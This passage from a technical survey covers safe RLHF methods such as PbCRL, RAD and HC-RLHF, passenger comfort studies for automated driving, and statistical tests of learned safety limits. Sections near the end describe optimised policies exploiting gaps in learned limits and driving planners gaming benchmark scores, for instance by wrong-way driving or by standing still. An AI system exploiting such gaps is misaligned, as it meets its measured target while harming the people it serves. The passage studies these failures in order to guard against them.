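The cost model first trains on 18,000 queries about stored trajectories, with m fixed at 1. While the policy trains, the annotator answers another 2,000 queries about its new trajectories, and PbCRL adjusts m to bring the share of trajectories that the model labels unsafe closer to the annotator's share. Li and colleagues describe this adjustment as gradient descent on m, but the gradient as written is zero because the predicted share is a count in which m does not appear, so an implementation needs some approximation. Matching the shares corrects how many trajectories the model labels unsafe, but gives no information about how unsafe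 they are.

In Goal, where the limit is 20, the second stage's additional queries lowered the average cost to 18.5, from 22.7 with stored trajectories alone.

### Did the tail come back?

Li and colleagues compared PbCRL with a policy trained on the true cost and with one trained on a plain Bradley–Terry cost model, as in Safe RLHF. The table gives the average true cost, followed by the reward, over five runs.

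| Task (limit) | Known cost | PbCRL | Plain Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (5) | 4.9 / 3,057 | 4.6 / 2,659 | 4.9 / 2,807 |
| Goal (20) | 20.7 / 23.5 | 18.5 / 23.4 | 27.0 / 24.3 |
| Push (35) | 36.2 / 4.8 | 34.9 / 3.2 | 41.9 / 4.1 |
| Button (40) | 38.3 / 9.0 | 37.5 / 8.7 | 50.8 / 9.0 |

In the three tasks with obstacles, the plain model exceeded the limit by 20% to 35%, while PbCRL stayed just below it. The Button task illustrates the original complaint, because the plain model classified slightly more runs correctly (82% against 80%) and still broke the limit. In Walker, where the robot only has to keep below a set speed, the plain model met the limit and earned more reward than PbCRL.

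To check the explanation, Li and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between the learned and true cost distributions, which is roughly how far the costs in one distribution must move to match the other. In Goal, the distance was 42.7 with the plain model and 16.8 with PbCRL, and the other two obstacle tasks gave similar results. This is better evidence of recovery than the theorem. In the blocked-road driving task, however, the distances were nearly the same (5.9 and 6.0), but PbCRL met the limit and the plain model did not, so something other than the shape of the distribution must account for the difference.

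The width of the dead zone also had a strong effect. In Goal, the true cost was 28.1 with m = 0, 27.5 with m = 0.1, 18.5 with m = 1 and 16.5 with m = 2. In practice, m works much like an adjustable safety margin. Li and colleagues reject the simpler remedy of training the plain model with a stricter limit because it gave a worse balance of reward and safety in their tests, and a designer would have to tune the limit for each task. But m also needs tuning, and a manufacturer that doesn't know the true costs can't easily tell which value is right, as with the tuned intervals for G-ACOL.

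RLSF did poorly in these tests. It earned only 5.8 in Goal, and its learned cost averaged 89.5 when the true cost was 8.2. Li and colleagues gave it labels for whole trajectories, which Chirra and colleagues had avoided in this task because long segments make RLSF overestimate the cost.

PbCRL uses 20,000 queries, fewer than ACOL's 100,000 and for a much harder problem, but answering them would still take 667 hours if each one required watching two one-minute drives. The stored trajectories came from a PPO-Lagrangian agent, the kind of agent that Li and colleagues train on the true cost as a benchmark. A manufacturer has no such agent before it knows the limit. The answers in the robot and driving tests also came from the true cost and contained no mistakes. When Li and colleagues reversed 10% of the preference labels in Goal, the Wasserstein distance for PbCRL rose from 16.8 to 36.8. At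 30%, PbCRL was slightly further from the truth than the plain model.

In a preliminary test on a small language model using the human labels from Safe RLHF, an AI judge rated PbCRL's answers more harmless than a baseline's 82.1% of the time, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF's answers.

### Limits on more than the average

Other successors of Safe RLHF change the limit but keep the cost model. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) presents RAD, which requires the model in training to be no more likely than a reference model to give an answer with a cost above z, for every cost level z. In the experiments, models trained with RAD gave less harmful answers than models trained with methods that limit the average cost, and they remained competitive in helpfulness.

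In principle, such a limit also avoids the problem that Li and colleagues describe. A correct ranking is enough, because stretching the cost scale so that +3 becomes +20 but the order stays the same doesn't affect whether one model meets the condition relative to another. However, the condition only makes the new model no worse than the reference, so if the reference is unacceptable, the new model may be too.

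*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several further variants. HC-RLHF requires a high-confidence safety guarantee, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates an answer.

The adaptive penalty weight and the model respond to each other during training and can swing back and forth. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that a developer deploys the last version of the model, not an average over the swings, and changes the updates to dampen the swings. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead.

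### People who agree only about safety

All these methods need answers about safety alone. Companies often have only general preferences from people who wanted different things. For example, one passenger might prefer a faster drive and another a smoother one, but both dislike near misses. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to extract what such preferences have in common.

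Lin and Brown assume that each person's reward is the sum of a personal part and a shared part, which is −K for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. If the personal part is at most R in size at each step and a drive has L steps, two drives can differ by at most 2LR in personal reward. So if K is greater than 2LR, everyone prefers any safe drive to any unsafe one. For 20 steps and R = 1, K has to exceed 40. Lin and Brown prove that, under this condition, a single reward model trained on enough of these mixed preferences will rank every safe drive above every unsafe one.

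The manufacturer could add this learned reward to the reward for a new task, but it also contains the personal goals. With mixed preferences, the Bradley–Terry model ranks drives by how often people would prefer them to the other drives, so large groups dominate. Lin and Brown calculate a share of the preferences above which a group can be certain that the learned ranking will be identical to its own. With n drives, this share is

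(n − 1) / (n + N),

where N is the smallest number of drives that the group ranks between any two drives on which people disagree. For ten drives it is 90% if N = 0 and 64% if N = 4. A smaller share can be enough: if there are only two groups and they rank the drives in exactly opposite orders, any majority determines the whole ranking. If most of the answers come from people who like to drive slowly, the learned reward will penalise speed as well as danger.

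Lin and Brown therefore combine behaviours instead of rewards. Their program infers which kinds of people gave the preferences and trains one policy, called a skill, for each kind. For a new task, a higher-level policy chooses which skill to use at each step, based only on that task's reward. If every skill is safe in every situation, so is any combination of them. The program also doesn't have to determine where the limit lies, because it never uses one.

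The results below compare the methods on six simulated robot tasks, averaged over three runs. A reward of 1 equals that of a method that knows the true safety costs, and a cost of 1 equals that of a method that ignores safety.

| Method | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| New task's reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Learned reward added with equal weight | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills (two versions) | 0.93 and 0.92 | 0.03 and 0.02 |
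| Separate preferences about safety | 1.04 | 0.01 |

The skills did better than the added reward on average, but in the Reach task one version had a safety cost of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the added reward. When one group supplied ten times as many preferences as the others, average reward fell by less than 0.02 with the skills and by at least 0.1 with the added reward. Separate preferences about safety gave the best results, so the skills are useful mainly for data that already exist. A manufacturer that is still planning its survey should ask about safety separately, as Dai and colleagues did.

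Lin and Brown acknowledge that people may disagree about what is safe, but their method would handle such disagreement badly. If some passengers don't mind close passes, the program may learn a skill for them that includes close passes, and the higher-level policy, which selects skills only by reward, will use that skill whenever it is the fastest.

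## What passengers' comfort ratings can supply

The earlier driving experiments generated passengers' answers with formulas that assumed every passenger had the same weights φ and that errors were independent. We can check both assumptions against studies in which real people rated automated driving.

Each study left something out. *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) had people close their eyes while a simulator pushed them in different directions, to isolate the effect of motion. *Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving* (Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator that did not move, so people could judge only what they saw. *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving* (Peng, Wei and colleagues) combined motion with a view of the road but included no interactions with other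 road users. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025) used a moving simulator and had a pedestrian cross the road. Only *Does the testing environment matter?* (Papaioannou and Shyrokau, 2026) compared a simulator with a real road, but it measured carsickness.

| Study | People | What they rated | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
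| de Winkel and colleagues | 23 | 136 single pushes | any number, with an average push set at 100 |
| Peng and colleagues | 24 | 3 driving styles on 24 road sections | −5 to +5 |
| van Elburg and colleagues | 32 | a bend and a stop in 2 styles, with and without a pedestrian | a knob from 0 to 10 |
| Beggiato and colleagues | 28 | a city drive and 3 approaches to a truck, repeated after a year | a lever from 0 to 100 |
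| Papaioannou and Shyrokau | 28 in the simulator, 47 on the road and a test track | 25 minutes as a passenger watching videos | a sickness rating every minute |

Not all of these scales can locate a limit. On the knob, 5 is borderline, lower values are unacceptable and higher ones acceptable. A reading therefore gives a drive's distance from the limit, which the CBAI model requires. The lever has no borderline value. De Winkel and colleagues solved this problem by asking people afterwards which numbers they would attach to labels from "Excellent" to "Terrible". A manufacturer can do the same with one extra question.

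Passengers could also be asked directly for a verdict. *A comparison of two methodologies for subjective evaluation of comfort* (Peng, Hajiseyedjavadi and Merat, 2022) tests a method that offers them only two answers. Separate ratings may also be more reliable than continuous ones. *Development and Evaluation of Comfort Assessment Approaches for Passengers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) compares ratings on a smartphone with continuous pressing, and according to van Elburg and colleagues, the smartphone ratings were more repeatable and less biased.

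### Acceleration and jerk

In an experiment by de Winkel and colleagues, stronger acceleration made 22 of the 23 participants less comfortable. For a smooth forward push, the typical participant rated anything up to 0.28 m/s² as excellent and anything above 2.12 m/s² as terrible. A manufacturer could limit acceleration to the top of the middle rating, "So-so", which was 1.23 m/s² for forward pushes and 0.98 m/s² for sideways ones.

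Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, is harder to interpret. Higher jerk went with less discomfort for 12 participants, more discomfort for six, and no clear change for five, although designers usually try to keep jerk low. The shape of the pushes explains part of this. A smooth push with peak acceleration A and duration T has a peak jerk of 2πA/T, so doubling the peak jerk at the same peak acceleration halves the duration. Some participants said that a very short push hardly mattered, while others disliked the stronger kick.

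Peng and colleagues also found that people were more comfortable on road sections with higher forward jerk. A manufacturer that recorded only acceleration and jerk might conclude that jerk reduces discomfort and favour abrupt controllers. Adding raters would make this misleading estimate of jerk's effect more precise. To correct it, the manufacturer would have to record how long each acceleration lasts and include drives in which duration and jerk vary separately.

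Peng and colleagues used a longer list of eight measurements, including speed, sideways acceleration and the car's position on the road, but these accounted for only 11% of the variation in comfort ratings. The share rose to 47% when the statistical model also included who was rating and which of the three controllers was driving.

The controller's effect on ratings is a problem for a linear constraint. After allowing for all eight measurements, the controllers' average ratings still varied with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Two controllers with identical features would then typically differ by about 1.5 points on the 11-point scale, though three controllers are too few for a good estimate. Because φᵀx would be the same for both, the manufacturer would need better features, not more raters, to distinguish them.

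### Other cars and pedestrians

Van Elburg and colleagues' study shows that one of these missing features might be the presence of a pedestrian. Their simulated car drove round a bend and braked for a stop sign, either calmly or more dynamically. In half of the drives, a pedestrian crossed in front of the car, but the accelerations were the same. The pedestrian had no significant effect on comfort when the car drove calmly, but doubled the drop in comfort when it drove dynamically.

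A linear constraint can reproduce this only if it includes a feature for the combination, such as how hard the car brakes when someone is in front of it.

Distance to other vehicles matters in a similar way. In the first year of the experiment by Beggiato and colleagues, the car approached a slower truck, began braking 12.5 metres behind it and came within 9.2 metres. A year later, it began braking at 6 metres and came within 2.7. Discomfort rose substantially, even though nobody could feel the braking in the stationary simulator.

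### The vibration standard

Using an existing standard may not let a manufacturer avoid these questions. ISO's *Mechanical vibration and shock* (1997), known as ISO 2631-1, defines how to measure whole-body vibration from 0.5 to 80 Hz for health, comfort and perception, and from 0.1 to 0.5 Hz for motion sickness. But its guidance on how vibration affects people is in informative annexes, which are not binding.

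Many driving manoeuvres produce motion at frequencies below the standard's comfort range. A lane change that pushes passengers to one side and then the other over four seconds has a main frequency of 0.25 Hz, which the standard covers under motion sickness. The standard also measures only vibration, so passing close to another vehicle and driving on an empty road get the same result if the car moves in the same way.

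Even for motion alone, the standard's comfort model predicted ratings poorly. When De Winkel and colleagues fitted it to each participant separately, it explained 24% of the variation in ratings for the median participant. A model of how strongly people perceive a movement explained 64%. Over the range they tested, the standard's model predicts more discomfort at higher frequencies, but participants reported less.

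Engineers still use limits on motion because a car can compute them by itself. The planner in *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler et al., 2026) restricts acceleration and jerk according to a driver profile such as "normal" or "aggressive". Such limits are easy to check, but they cannot replace a constraint learned from passengers, because passengers also react to what they see.

### Substitutes for asking

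Sensors that measure discomfort directly might reduce the number of questions passengers need to answer. Van Elburg and colleagues filmed people's faces during the most uncomfortable drive and could analyse 24 of them. Fifteen showed no detectable reaction. Eight of the other nine showed a happy expression, and fear was never the main emotion.

Skin conductance, which rises with stress, was more useful but added little to the car's acceleration data. A neural network that used only the accelerations predicted people's comfort ratings with an average error of 1.33 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Adding skin conductance gave an average error of 1.35. Posture is another possible signal. *Improving Intelligent Vehicle Control with a Prediction Model of Passenger Comfort* describes a test in which 60 people rode in a real car while a trained driver imitated automated manoeuvres, and uses their postural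 instability to predict comfort. Training any such model still requires comfort ratings.

Recordings of people's own driving are another source of data that is easy to collect, but people may not accept as passengers the way they drive. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), people rated a replay of their own driving significantly lower than a more passive style. Peng and colleagues found that people were more comfortable when the car's speed resembled their own, but less comfortable when its sideways jerk did. This could be a problem for methods such as CoCoRL, which assume that demonstrated drives respect the limit.

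### Questions chosen for real people

Researchers have actively chosen which questions to ask people about driving for years, mostly to learn a reward. In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues picked pairs of simulated drives so that each answer would rule out as many candidate reward weights as possible, and Erdem Bıyık and colleagues were developing the approach further by 2020. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) selects questions in groups, because choosing them one at a time makes people wait for the computer. In its study, real users answered 150 questions, of which about 70 were enough to produce driving that looked safe and sensible.

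The 70 answers are far fewer than the roughly 1,000 verdicts the tuned methods needed in the simulator, but the tasks are different. The answers were used to fit four weights well enough for the driving to look right to the researchers, not to identify the best acceptable controller among several similar ones. They were also comparisons, which cannot locate a limit.

Later studies put the questions in other settings:

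- *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) asks for a preference at the moment in a drive when the answer matters, for example whether to slow down or overtake. With simulated experts this took fewer questions than the alternatives. Real people then tried it online and rated how well it had timed its questions.
- *PECAN* (2024) compares active questioning with letting users set the driving style themselves. It counts how many questions or clicks they needed to reach a randomly assigned speed and following distance, so it measures how easily people can steer the system, not what they like.
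- *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) builds its driver models from real laps of a test track, but one of these models, not a person, answers the questions in its experiment.

The number of ratings a person can give in one visit also limits these methods. In *ProVoice* (2026), a virtual-reality study of voice assistants in cars, each person rated 15 designs in one session and 13 in another during a visit of 60 to 75 minutes. The number was a compromise, since longer sessions tire people and make their ratings less reliable. If driving controllers took about as long to rate, collecting 1,000 ratings would require 36 people making one visit each.

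### Asking the same person twice

It may take many more than 36, because the calculation treats 28 answers from one person as if they came from 28 people. The confidence intervals in ACOL and G-ACOL do the same. But asking a passenger about the same ride again adds no new information if they always give the same verdict.

Real passengers rate comfort fairly consistently. Beggiato and colleagues showed 28 people an identical city drive twice, a year apart, and the rank correlation between their two average ratings was 0.71, where 1 would mean that the order of the passengers from least to most uncomfortable was the same both times. Van Elburg and colleagues also found mostly reasonable to good agreement when people repeated a drive on the same day. But they removed inconsistent answers before averaging, and a manufacturer that did the same might discard the people who are undecided.

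The cost of this consistency is easy to calculate. Suppose n people each give k answers with variance σ², and two answers from the same person have correlation r. The variance of the average is

(σ²/nk) · (1 + (k − 1)r),

so the nk answers are worth only nk/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. Let forty volunteers rate the same drive 25 times each, and take r = 0.71 as a rough guide. Their 1,000 answers are then worth about 56. Even an unlimited number of repetitions would be worth no more than 1/0.71, or 1.4, answers per person.

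A manufacturer would normally show each volunteer different drives, which helps. But some people give higher ratings than others whatever they are shown, and Peng and colleagues attribute 18% of the variation in comfort ratings to such differences. With r = 0.18, the 1,000 answers are worth about 188 independent ones for estimating average comfort. The true standard error is 2.3 times what the formula for independent answers gives, so a 95% confidence interval based on that formula contains the true average only about 60% of the time.

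When the manufacturer compares two controllers rated by the same people, each person's tendency to rate high or low cancels out. It does not cancel when the manufacturer compares a controller with a limit, as CBAI requires. Recruiting more people would solve this problem, but collecting more answers from the same people would mostly not help. For example, 188 volunteers who each judged one drive would supply as much information about the average rating as 40 who each judged 25. If recruiting is expensive, the manufacturer can at least include a shift for each person in its statistical model, as Peng and colleagues do, so that the intervals have the right width.

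Earlier rides can also affect later answers. Before the final drives, van Elburg and colleagues falsely told participants that the car might now hit the pedestrian. One participant found the dynamic style more aggressive after this warning and was surprised to learn that the drive had not changed. Sickness builds up as well. In *Vestibular time constant and individual susceptibility to motion sickness in real-world driving*, passengers on a public road rated their sickness every two minutes for half an hour. Each passenger's fifteen ratings record one person gradually becoming ill, so they should not be treated as fifteen separate judgments of the driving. Adding raters does not remove such effects if everyone rides in the same order. Randomising the order and allowing time to recover would help.

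### One limit for everyone

Differences between people can be informative as well as a statistical nuisance. In the first city drive of Beggiato and colleagues, seven of the 28 participants never pressed the lever, while others reported a lot of discomfort in the same traffic. Four of the seven did not press it a year later either. People who trusted automated driving less beforehand tended to report more discomfort, as did women and younger participants, though with 28 people most of these correlations were not statistically significant.

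The results for jerk suggest that passengers differ in their weights as well as in how much discomfort they tolerate. If they differed only in tolerance, they would share φ and each have their own τ. But two passengers for whom jerk has opposite effects will rank the same controllers differently, and no choice of personal thresholds can account for that difference.

A manufacturer can still define one limit for everyone as a share of the population, such as the rule that 95% must accept the ride. Disagreement does not make this share meaningless, but it does affect how the share changes with the driving. De Winkel and colleagues cite an earlier study of Swedish rail passengers, in which 20% reported discomfort at a sideways acceleration of 0.84 m/s² and 50% at 1.18 m/s². If personal limits follow a bell curve, these two figures imply a mean of 1.18 and a standard deviation of 0.40. The 95%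 rule then allows

1.18 − 1.645 × 0.40 ≈ 0.52 m/s²,

less than half of what a majority would accept.

A linear model fitted to the two measured points reaches the 5% limit at 0.67 m/s², where the bell curve predicts that about 10% of passengers would object. More raters at the same two accelerations would not correct this error. The manufacturer could use an S-shaped curve, as Gelbart and colleagues do, but it should also test gentler rides, because the bell curve is only a guess about the most sensitive passengers.

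The 95% rule also requires many different people. If exactly 5% of all passengers would object to a controller, there is a 13% chance that forty volunteers would all accept it (0.95⁴⁰). It takes 59 volunteers to bring that chance below 5%. The volunteers also have to resemble the future passengers. De Winkel and colleagues recruited university staff and students with an average age of 29, and a larger sample from the same campus would not show how pensioners feel about the ride.

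If a passenger is consistent, repeated ratings from that passenger add almost nothing to a survey of the population, but they can quickly locate the passenger's own limit. Suppose fifteen controllers are ordered from gentle to harsh and the passenger accepts all of them up to some point. Four rides are enough to find that point if the first tests the eighth controller and each later ride tests the middle of whichever half remains. This search fails if passengers disagree about which controllers are harsher, in which case each person's weights have to be learned as well.

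Beggiato and colleagues recommend driving profiles that people can select, or a car that adapts to their discomfort as it drives. Either would suit a private car better than a shared one. If four strangers share a taxi that satisfies the 95% rule and their reactions are independent, the chance that at least one objects is still 19%.

### From the simulator to the road

Most of these ratings come from simulators, and so would the manufacturer's if it wanted to show people bad controllers safely. Papaioannou and Shyrokau tested how well sickness ratings carry over. They recreated a recorded road drive in a moving simulator and compared the results with those from the original road and from a test track. After 25 minutes, average sickness was 2.74 on the road, 2.34 on the test track and only 1.07 in the simulator. (A rating of 6 means slight nausea, and anyone who reached it stopped.)

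The main reason is that a simulator has little room to move. To reproduce an acceleration that oscillates with peak A and frequency f, the platform has to travel A/(2πf)² to each side. A peak of 1 m/s² requires 2.5 centimetres at 1 Hz, but 63 centimetres at 0.2 Hz, or 127 centimetres from end to end. The platform had only 67 centimetres in total, so the simulator weakened the slow movements, which cause most sickness.

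The simulator group were different people, with an average age of 22 rather than 28, so some of the gap may not be due to the simulator. But the two groups were about equally susceptible to motion sickness, according to a questionnaire.

A gap like this is a greater problem for a limit than for a ranking. If the manufacturer allows an average sickness of 2, the drive passes in the simulator and fails on the road. Even if the simulator ratings put every controller in the right order, the manufacturer would accept too many of them. More simulator raters would make the average more precise but would not close the gap.

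The simulator lowers ratings by an amount that depends on the length of the ride, so the manufacturer can't treat this amount as one more unknown weight and estimate it from a few rides on the road. The simulator and road ratings did not differ significantly for the first 12 minutes, so a correction that is right for a long trip would be too large for a short one. The manufacturer also can't calculate the correction from the motion alone, because the standard measure of sickness-inducing motion was nine to ten times lower in the simulator than on the road, but the final ratings were only 2.6 times lower.

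The manufacturer could therefore use the simulator for short manoeuvres, where slow movements matter less, and for near misses, which would be dangerous to test in a real car. It could use a test track for long rides, because sickness on the track was much closer to sickness on the road. The track would not show how much real traffic worries people, so the manufacturer also needs trials on public roads, using controllers it already has good reason to consider safe.

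## Checking a system against a learned limit

Before putting a controller on a public road, the manufacturer needs evidence that passengers will accept it. The learning procedure already provides some, because its recommendation is right with probability at least 1 − δ. But this guarantee depends on conditions, and the data can't reveal when several of them fail.

### What the guarantee covers

For δ = 0.05, the theorem of Lindner and colleagues means the following. If the manufacturer could run ACOL many times on the same problem, with new readings each time, at least 95% of the runs would return the best feasible controller. This holds under three conditions:

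- The features describe everything about a controller that affects people's judgments.
- The constraint value is a weighted sum of those features.
- The errors in the readings are independent, average out to zero and are no larger than the intervals assume.

A correct recommendation is only the best option on the list, and under a majority rule up to half of all passengers may still reject it.

The 95% also applies to the procedure, not to any particular controller it produces. Suppose the manufacturer runs the procedure for twenty car models and each run has an error probability of exactly 5%. The chance of at least one wrong recommendation is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To keep that chance below 5%, the manufacturer would have to set δ to 0.0025 for each model.

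### When the conditions fail

ACOL can recommend a controller that nobody has ridden with, because evaluations of other controllers are enough to estimate φ. This is efficient, but it is risky if the features are incomplete. Suppose the features record braking and gaps to other cars but not distance to pedestrians. The evaluated controllers all kept well clear of pedestrians, but the recommended one doesn't. The model might predict a constraint value of −0.3 for it, with a narrow interval, when passengers would put it at +0.2. A few rides near pedestrians with the recommended controller would expose the error.

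The guarantee may also fail in new surroundings, because the theorem covers only judgments made under the conditions in which people gave their evaluations. A guarantee obtained in a simulator doesn't extend to the road if people judge the same drive differently there. Tuned intervals have no guarantee even in the simulator, since the proof covers only the theoretical width.

Optimisation makes small errors in φ matter more because it pushes a policy towards drives where those errors change whether a drive is within the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and the true weight of a close pass is 0.2, but the manufacturer has estimated the weight as 0.15. For an ordinary drive with one or two close passes, the error is at most 0.1 and probably harmless. But if close passes save time and the manufacturer trains a policy to drive as fast as the learned limit allows, the policy can make six of them.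 Six close passes total 0.9 under the estimated weight, which is within the limit, but 1.2 under the passengers' true weight, which exceeds it.

*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in automated driving. It examined planners, the programs that choose a car's path, before and after training or search to raise their benchmark score. The score combines collisions, road departures, progress, time to collision and comfort. Engineers wrote it by hand, so it isn't a learned limit, but it has two faults that a learned limit can share.

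The first is a missing feature, since the score gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. Zhu and colleagues built 42 matched pairs of drives by shifting the path sideways into oncoming lanes. The wrong-way drives covered an average of 8.8 metres against traffic, but the average score changed by only 0.00002. Training could make this fault more common. After reinforcement learning, one planner's overall score rose from 0.863 to 0.905, while a separate measure of driving in the right direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Another planner improved on both measures, so the decline isn't inevitable.

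The second fault is a threshold that hardly anything exceeds. Only 0.14% of the drives in one benchmark failed its comfort check. On another benchmark, training raised a planner's average peak jerk without clearly changing its comfort pass rate in tests where the other cars did not react to the planner. More jerk below the threshold would be acceptable if the threshold marked the point where passengers start to object, but a threshold that nearly every drive stays under is little help in finding that point.

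Gains could also depend on the simulator. In some comparisons, an improvement turned into a loss when Zhu and colleagues switched between replaying a planned path exactly and simulating how a car would follow it.

### A hundred chances to pass

Even if the model has no faults, an unacceptable option is more likely to pass the test by luck when the list is long. Suppose the list contains 100 unacceptable options, each with an independent 1% chance of passing. The probability that the test rejects all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one passes. If the unacceptable options have the highest rewards, as fast and careless controllers might, the manufacturer will then choose one of the unacceptable options that passed.

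The intervals in ACOL allow for this by dividing the error probability among the options. With 100 options and δ = 0.05, each interval has at most a 0.05% chance of missing the true value. The chance that any of them misses is therefore at most 5%, whether or not the errors are independent.

The number of evaluations needed for this protection grows slowly with the number of options. For the same precision, a hundred options require about 2.5 times as many evaluations as one. All 3.5 billion drives in the earlier example would require about eight times as many as one, if the linear model were correct.

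The allowance covers random errors on a list that the manufacturer fixed before collecting the readings. It doesn't cover a missing feature, which can let through a whole group of bad options. It also doesn't cover a policy that the manufacturer trains later, unless the interval holds for every possible feature vector, as the wide interval in G-ACOL does. The neural networks that learn costs from comparisons have no such interval, so a long search may well find behaviour that the network wrongly accepts.

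### Testing the chosen controller on fresh trials

Testing the chosen controller with new passengers avoids most of these problems. The new data played no part in choosing the controller, so the results need no correction for selection. The test also requires only a clear definition of a violation, such as a passenger rejecting the ride, and not features or a linear model.

If the true violation rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the manufacturer needs

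0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ log(0.05)/log(0.99) ≈ 298.1,

which means 299 trials without a single violation. If it decides beforehand to tolerate one violation, it needs 473 trials. For a rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995 trials without any.

A controller must be much better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. One with a true violation rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a violation, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance.

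The selection problem returns if the manufacturer tests controllers until one passes. Suppose it tests ten, each with a true rate of 1%. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Lowering each controller's chance of passing to 0.5% would keep the overall chance to at most 5%, but each controller would then need 528 trials. Adjusting a controller after seeing which drives went wrong and then repeating the same drives is worse, because those drives are no longer an independent test.

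The trials must also be independent and resemble the car's future use. Forty volunteers who take 299 rides between them don't provide 299 independent verdicts. If all the rides take place in dry weather, the result applies only to dry weather.

### A safety test for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build a separate check into the training of language models. Like Safe RLHF, their method (HC-RLHF) learns one model of how helpful an answer is and another of how harmful it is. It then works as follows:

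1. Divide the available prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harmfulness cost, plus a safety margin, within the limit.
3. Have the trained model answer the test prompts, and use the cost model to assign a cost to each answer.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true average cost, and release the model only if the bound is at most zero. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

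The bound comes from Student's t-test:

average cost + t · s/√m,

where m is the number of test answers, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t depends on the permitted error probability δ. For δ = 0.1 and a large test set, t is about 1.28.

Suppose the average cost on the test set is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 4. With 4,000 answers, the bound is −0.1 + 0.08 = −0.02, and the model passes. With 1,000 answers, the bound is −0.1 + 0.16 = 0.06, and the method returns "No Solution Found". The model may still be safe, but the data are insufficient to show it. The developer can collect more data or go back to an earlier model.

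The proof is short. The method can release an unsafe model only if the true average is above zero and the calculated bound is not. The bound would then be below the true average, which happens with probability at most δ. The argument doesn't depend on how step 2 produced the model. The safety margin in that step only makes the model more likely to pass. Chittepu and colleagues make the margin larger than the ordinary formula would, because training repeatedly checks new versions of the model against the same data. (For a limit other than zero, step 4 must subtract the limit from each cost, which the printed algorithm omits.)

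The main experiment on the guarantee ran the method 30 times with δ = 0.1, using resampled training sets of 1,000 examples. The method never released an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, the probability of 30 successes would be only 4%, so the result supports the guarantee. But all 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the experiment shows that training produced safe candidates but doesn't show whether the test would catch an unsafe one.

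A second experiment used stricter limits, with one run for each.

| Limit on average cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| HC-RLHF | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

In both experiments, "safe" means safe according to the learned cost model. The test limits the error from using a finite number of answers, but it can't detect errors in the costs themselves. If the cost model underestimates rare and extreme harm, as Li and colleagues found with simulated robots, the test can give high confidence in a wrong average. As some separate evidence, GPT-4 compared answers to 100 new prompts and judged the HC-RLHF answer less harmful for 46, the Safe RLHF answer for 29, and the two tied for 25.

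The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but Chittepu and colleagues point out that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. The t-test also assumes that the average of the test costs roughly follows a bell curve, which is doubtful if a few very rare answers account for most of the harm. A different formula, Hoeffding's inequality, avoids this assumption if the costs have a known range.

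A car manufacturer could use the same test with passengers' own verdicts in step 3, so the result wouldn't depend on a cost model. Suppose the limit is a simple majority and 40% of all passengers would object to the controller. With δ = 0.1, about 40 verdicts from different people would give the controller a 50% chance of passing, and about 160 would raise the chance to 90%.

### Training with the limit, testing with it or watching for it

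A manufacturer can put a learned limit to three uses, and an error in the limit has different consequences in each.

| Use | Consequence of an error | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Specification for training | The policy moves towards behaviour that the limit wrongly allows | New human verdicts on the finished policy |
| Pass/fail rule in testing | Bad controllers pass or good ones fail | A rule learned from data not used in training |
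| Monitor during operation | The car misses discomfort or reacts when nothing is wrong | Alarm levels tested on new passengers |

The methods of Li and colleagues and of Lin and Brown are examples of the first use. Because training searches for high rewards, this use is the most likely to exploit errors in the learned limit. Testing the policy against the same limit would not help, since a policy that has found a gap in the limit will pass a test with the same gap.

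A learned limit can serve as a pass/fail rule for thousands of simulated drives without further human evaluation, but it can be badly wrong if those drives differ from the ones used to set it. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a case from Bench2Drive, a benchmark of difficult traffic situations. Its comfort test sets bounds on acceleration, turning and jerk, and a moment of driving counts as comfortable only if every value is within its bounds. The bounds come from ordinary human driving, so a car fails the test when it correctly brakes hard or swerves sharply, as many of the benchmark's situations require.

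A car that stands still passes the comfort test. In an analysis that the paper cites, the comfort scores of eight driving models had a correlation of 0.97 with the time each model spent stationary. This came from programming errors and from dividing drives into equal periods of time, which rewards waiting. Dividing them by distance instead reduced the correlation to 0.06. The paper concludes that the comfort score is not useful for ranking planners on this benchmark.

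The manufacturer could easily miss this failure if it looked only at the pass rate. It would help to also run the rule on a few drives where the right verdict is obvious, such as one where the car never leaves the kerb or one where it brakes hard to avoid a child.

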